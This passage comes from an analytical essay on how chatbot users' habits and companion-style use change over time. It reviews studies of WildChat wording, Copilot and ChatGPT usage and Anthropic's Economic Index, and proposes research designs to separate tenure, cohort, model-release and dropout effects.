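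ChatGPT's users may also behave differently from Copilot's. Copilot users narrowed their use over time, with 10% to 30% fewer kinds of task and topic in their last quarter than in their first. The ChatGPT donors seem to have broadened theirs. The average donor's variety of topics, measured by the Shannon index, rose from about 1.0 in May 2024 to 1.7 by mid-2025. If Karnam and colleagues used natural logarithms, that is like going from about three equally common topics to five or six. More conversations per month would raise the index somewhat even if people's interests stayed the same. But people may explore less with a search engine's chatbot than with ChatGPT, and the donors had all kept using ChatGPT for at least 90 days.

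Hicke and Tomlinson also point out that averages can hide people who change in opposite directions. The averages could be nearly flat even if a few Copilot users grew very attached and a similar number lost interest.

### How quickly habits form

In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) examined how soon people settle into a way of addressing a chatbot. They used about 140,000 WildChat sessions from 7,955 users, recorded between April 2023 and May 2024. They separated the request in each session's first message from the words around it. In "please write a Python program", for example, "write a Python program" is the request and "please" is the surrounding wording. They then converted each piece of text into a list of numbers and used these to measure how much a user's sessions differed.

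Users kept making new kinds of request, about two in every three sessions, but their wording settled much faster. Within about five sessions, the average user had two to four ways of phrasing a request and rarely added another. Different users settled on different wording, so they weren't all discovering the same best way to talk to a chatbot.

Zhu and colleagues also fitted a model much like the formula above, with a baseline for each user and an effect of session number. The odds that a message contained "hi" fell by about 0.6% per session, or a quarter over 50 sessions. Over the same span, the odds of "please" rose by about 3% and the odds of "you" fell by about 4%. Reeves and Nass expected greetings to shrink as people got to know each other, and the decline in "hi" modestly supports this. Otherwise, courtesy barely changed, as one would expect from an automatic social response.

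However, their model has no term for date, so the effect of session number includes anything that changed for everyone between April 2023 and May 2024. A small total effect could be two larger effects partly cancelling each other out. Opening messages are also a poor measure of how often people thank a chatbot, since they mostly do so after it has helped them.

Early wording predicted later wording very well. People who used "hi" in one of their first five sessions used it in 21% of their later ones, compared with 0.4% for everyone else. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the early sessions shape the later ones. But some people are probably more inclined to greet chatbots to begin with. The statistical model allows for differences between users but assumes they are unrelated to what people did in their first five sessions, so it can't rule out that this inclination explains the pattern.

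People's habits seemed to change when they tried a new model. WildChat offered GPT-3.5 from the start and GPT-4 from October 2023, and 246 people had more than three sessions with each. Their wording varied little across their last few sessions with GPT-3.5, but their first sessions with GPT-4 differed from those about as much as a new user's sessions differ from one another.

Part of that difference may be unrelated to GPT-4. Wording drifts slightly over time, so two successive groups of sessions will usually differ more than the sessions within one group. Comparing two successive groups of GPT-3.5 sessions would show how much to subtract for this drift. The users also chose when to switch, perhaps because they had a new kind of task.

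If a person's companion framing settles as quickly as their wording, and a new model leads them to reconsider it, then their companion share should stay flat for months and step up or down when the model changes. This pattern would combine a stable response to cues with strong habits, and averaged over many users it could look like a steady rise. But neither Zhu and colleagues nor Hicke and Tomlinson measured companion framing, and their data end in May and September 2024, before most of the rise in the donated histories. WildChat also identifies users only by their internet address, so it can split one person into several users or merge several people into one.

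### Personal use by sign-up date

AI companies know when each account was created, and some have published results by account age. These results cover personal use, a much broader category than companionship. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), the March Economic Index report, analysed Claude conversations from one week in February 2026. Personal matters made up 38% of conversations among people who had signed up a year earlier and 44% among the newest users.

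A single week of data can't separate the effect of tenure from that of cohort, because users with the same tenure all signed up at the same time. The result therefore doesn't settle whether people drift towards personal talk as they get used to a chatbot, though at face value it counts against that idea. The longer-term users may always have preferred work, and Anthropic notes that many early adopters could be programmers. Anthropic also had no data on people who had signed up a year earlier and since quit. Some of the requests most typical of new users were for haikus, sports scores and party food, none of which implies companionship.

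The overall personal share rose from 35% in November 2025 to 42% in February 2026, which Anthropic attributes partly to an influx of casual users. Newcomers can't easily explain all of the rise, because even replacing every year-old account with a new one would add only six points, and nothing close to that turnover happened in three months. A drop in students' coursework explains some of the rest. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations, partly because of winter holidays, which raised the share of every other kind of use. With coursework excluded, personal use rose from about 43% to 48%, or about five points instead of seven.

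ChatGPT data suggest that existing users changed how they used the chatbot. Chatterji and colleagues found that the share of messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% by July 2025. More than two-thirds of the growth in non-work use occurred within groups of people who had signed up at the same time. This is nearly the reverse of the Copilot result. The data cover the same chatbot as the donated histories and much of the same period.

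A rise in the personal share of a sign-up group's use doesn't show that individuals changed. If people who use ChatGPT for work move to a company account or another chatbot, the group's personal share rises even if nobody in it starts using ChatGPT more for personal purposes. Where individuals did change, the growth combines the effects of time since sign-up and calendar date. OpenAI publishes recent usage by age, region and typical gender of first names, but not by sign-up date. Publishing usage by sign-up date would at least let outsiders see whether long-standing and newer users respond to a new model at the same time.

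### Dates when only some users get a new model

The best evidence from ordinary logs would come from releases that reach some users before others. Suppose paying users get a warmer model in June and free users get it in September. If the companion share rises from 6% to 9% among paying users over the summer and from 6% to 7% among free users, the model accounts for about two points of the paying users' increase. The remaining point comes from whatever affected both groups, including another three months of use. This estimate holds only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which researchers can partly check by comparing their trends in the months before June.

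Researchers could tell the causes apart with the donated histories, which record the model behind each reply. Only the 91 donors with a paid subscription could return to GPT-4o after its withdrawal in August 2025. If GPT-4o's manner mattered, the companion share among these donors should have diverged from the share among the others. Researchers should compare donors by whether they had access to GPT-4o, not by whether they used it, because people who want company may be more likely to choose the warmer model.

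The sample may be too small, though. Suppose individual changes in companion share have a standard deviation of 15 points, a figure invented for illustration. With 91 paying and 209 free users, a difference would have to be about five points for researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting it, but the average rise from May 2024 to mid-2025 was 3.4 points. A before-and-after comparison of all 300 donors could detect a change of about 2.4 points, but it would have no comparison group to account for other changes that happened at the same time.

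Those other changes can be large. Anthropic (2026) found in its June Economic Index report that the personal share of Claude conversations rises from around 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, when people also ask for more emotional support. A 31-day month can have eight weekend days or ten, and if daily traffic is constant, that difference alone moves the monthly personal share by about one percentage point. A comparison of July with September should therefore match days of the week and use the same months of the previous year to allow for holidays.

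### Months when the model stays the same

Researchers can look for the effect of tenure in periods when the model stayed the same. Free users of ChatGPT had GPT-3.5 until May 2024, so someone who joined in January 2023 had more than a year with it. If closeness grows with use, that person's companion share should have risen over that period, and someone who joined in October 2023 should have followed the same curve nine months later. If both shares moved on the same dates, tenure didn't cause the change.

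The donated histories also allow this test and, unlike the Copilot data, go back to each person's first conversation. But OpenAI revised its models without renaming them, so researchers would need to leave out the weeks around known updates and accept that some updates are unknown. Also, few donors have long GPT-3.5 histories.

Donors may have deleted some chats before requesting their data, perhaps because they later felt embarrassed about confiding in ChatGPT. They have had longer to delete chats from 2023 than from 2025, so deletion alone could make confiding appear to increase over time. Asking donors whether they delete chats, and which kinds, would show how serious this problem is.

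### Random assignment at different points of use

The persona experiment on Agnes AI compared warm and cool personas among new users. A longer version could randomly assign users to get the warm persona on their first day, switch to it after three months, or keep the cool one throughout. On any date, the groups would differ only in which persona they had and for how long they had used it.

This design would also test the CASA paradigm against an explanation based on strong habits. If people respond to the chatbot's current cues, those who switch to the warm persona after three months should soon treat the chatbot as a companion as much as those who had that persona from the start. If people settle on a view of a chatbot in their first few sessions, the late switchers should change less. If closeness grows over time, they should lag at first and then catch up. Researchers can't run this test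 on chat histories that people have already donated, because they need to control the chatbot.

### Keeping people who quit

Following the same individuals over time removes the effect of newcomers but not of dropout. Suppose 100 people start in the same month, and over the next year half of them raise their companion share by four points and half lower it by four. The average change is zero. If only 40 of the first group and 20 of the second are still using the chatbot at the end, accurate measurements of those 60 will show a misleading average rise of 1.3 points.

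Real dropout is at least partly selective in this way. Zhu and colleagues found that people whose wording varied more in their first few sessions kept using the service for longer, so those who stayed already differed from those who left in their early sessions.

A company could avoid the problem by analyzing everyone who signed up in a given month, including those who later quit. It would then report how many had quit, their companion share before they did, and the number of companion turns per person who signed up, counting anyone who had left as having none.

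The donated histories can't provide this because every donor was still a user. Researchers could also recruit former users, who can request whatever data OpenAI still holds about them. The sample would miss people who had deleted their accounts, but even 50 histories from former users would show whether their companion use was falling, rising or absent when they stopped.

### Labels from users' messages alone

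Relabelling the donated histories with ChatGPT's replies hidden would show how much of the rise comes from drifting labels. Users' own words may be enough to label by, because Zhu and colleagues found that, of all the tasks they compared, requests for emotional support or companionship had the most distinctive wording. These requests differed from the same person's other requests nearly twice as much as random groups of sessions did.

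Hiding the replies from the labelling model would make some short answers impossible to classify. "Yes, please", for example, might accept a bedtime story or a spreadsheet formula. Such cases would make the labels less accurate in every year. That matters less than a bias that grows, but short answers may have become more common as ChatGPT's replies included more follow-up questions. Labelling only the first message of each conversation would avoid these answers but would miss people who turn to personal matters halfway through.

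People would also need to check the labels on early and late chats separately, without knowing each chat's date. Suppose the share of ordinary turns wrongly labeled as companion doubled from 3% in 2023 to 6% in 2025. To have an 80% chance of detecting that, they would need to check roughly 750 ordinary turns from each year, far more than the existing check covered. They would need even more if the turns came from only a few conversations.
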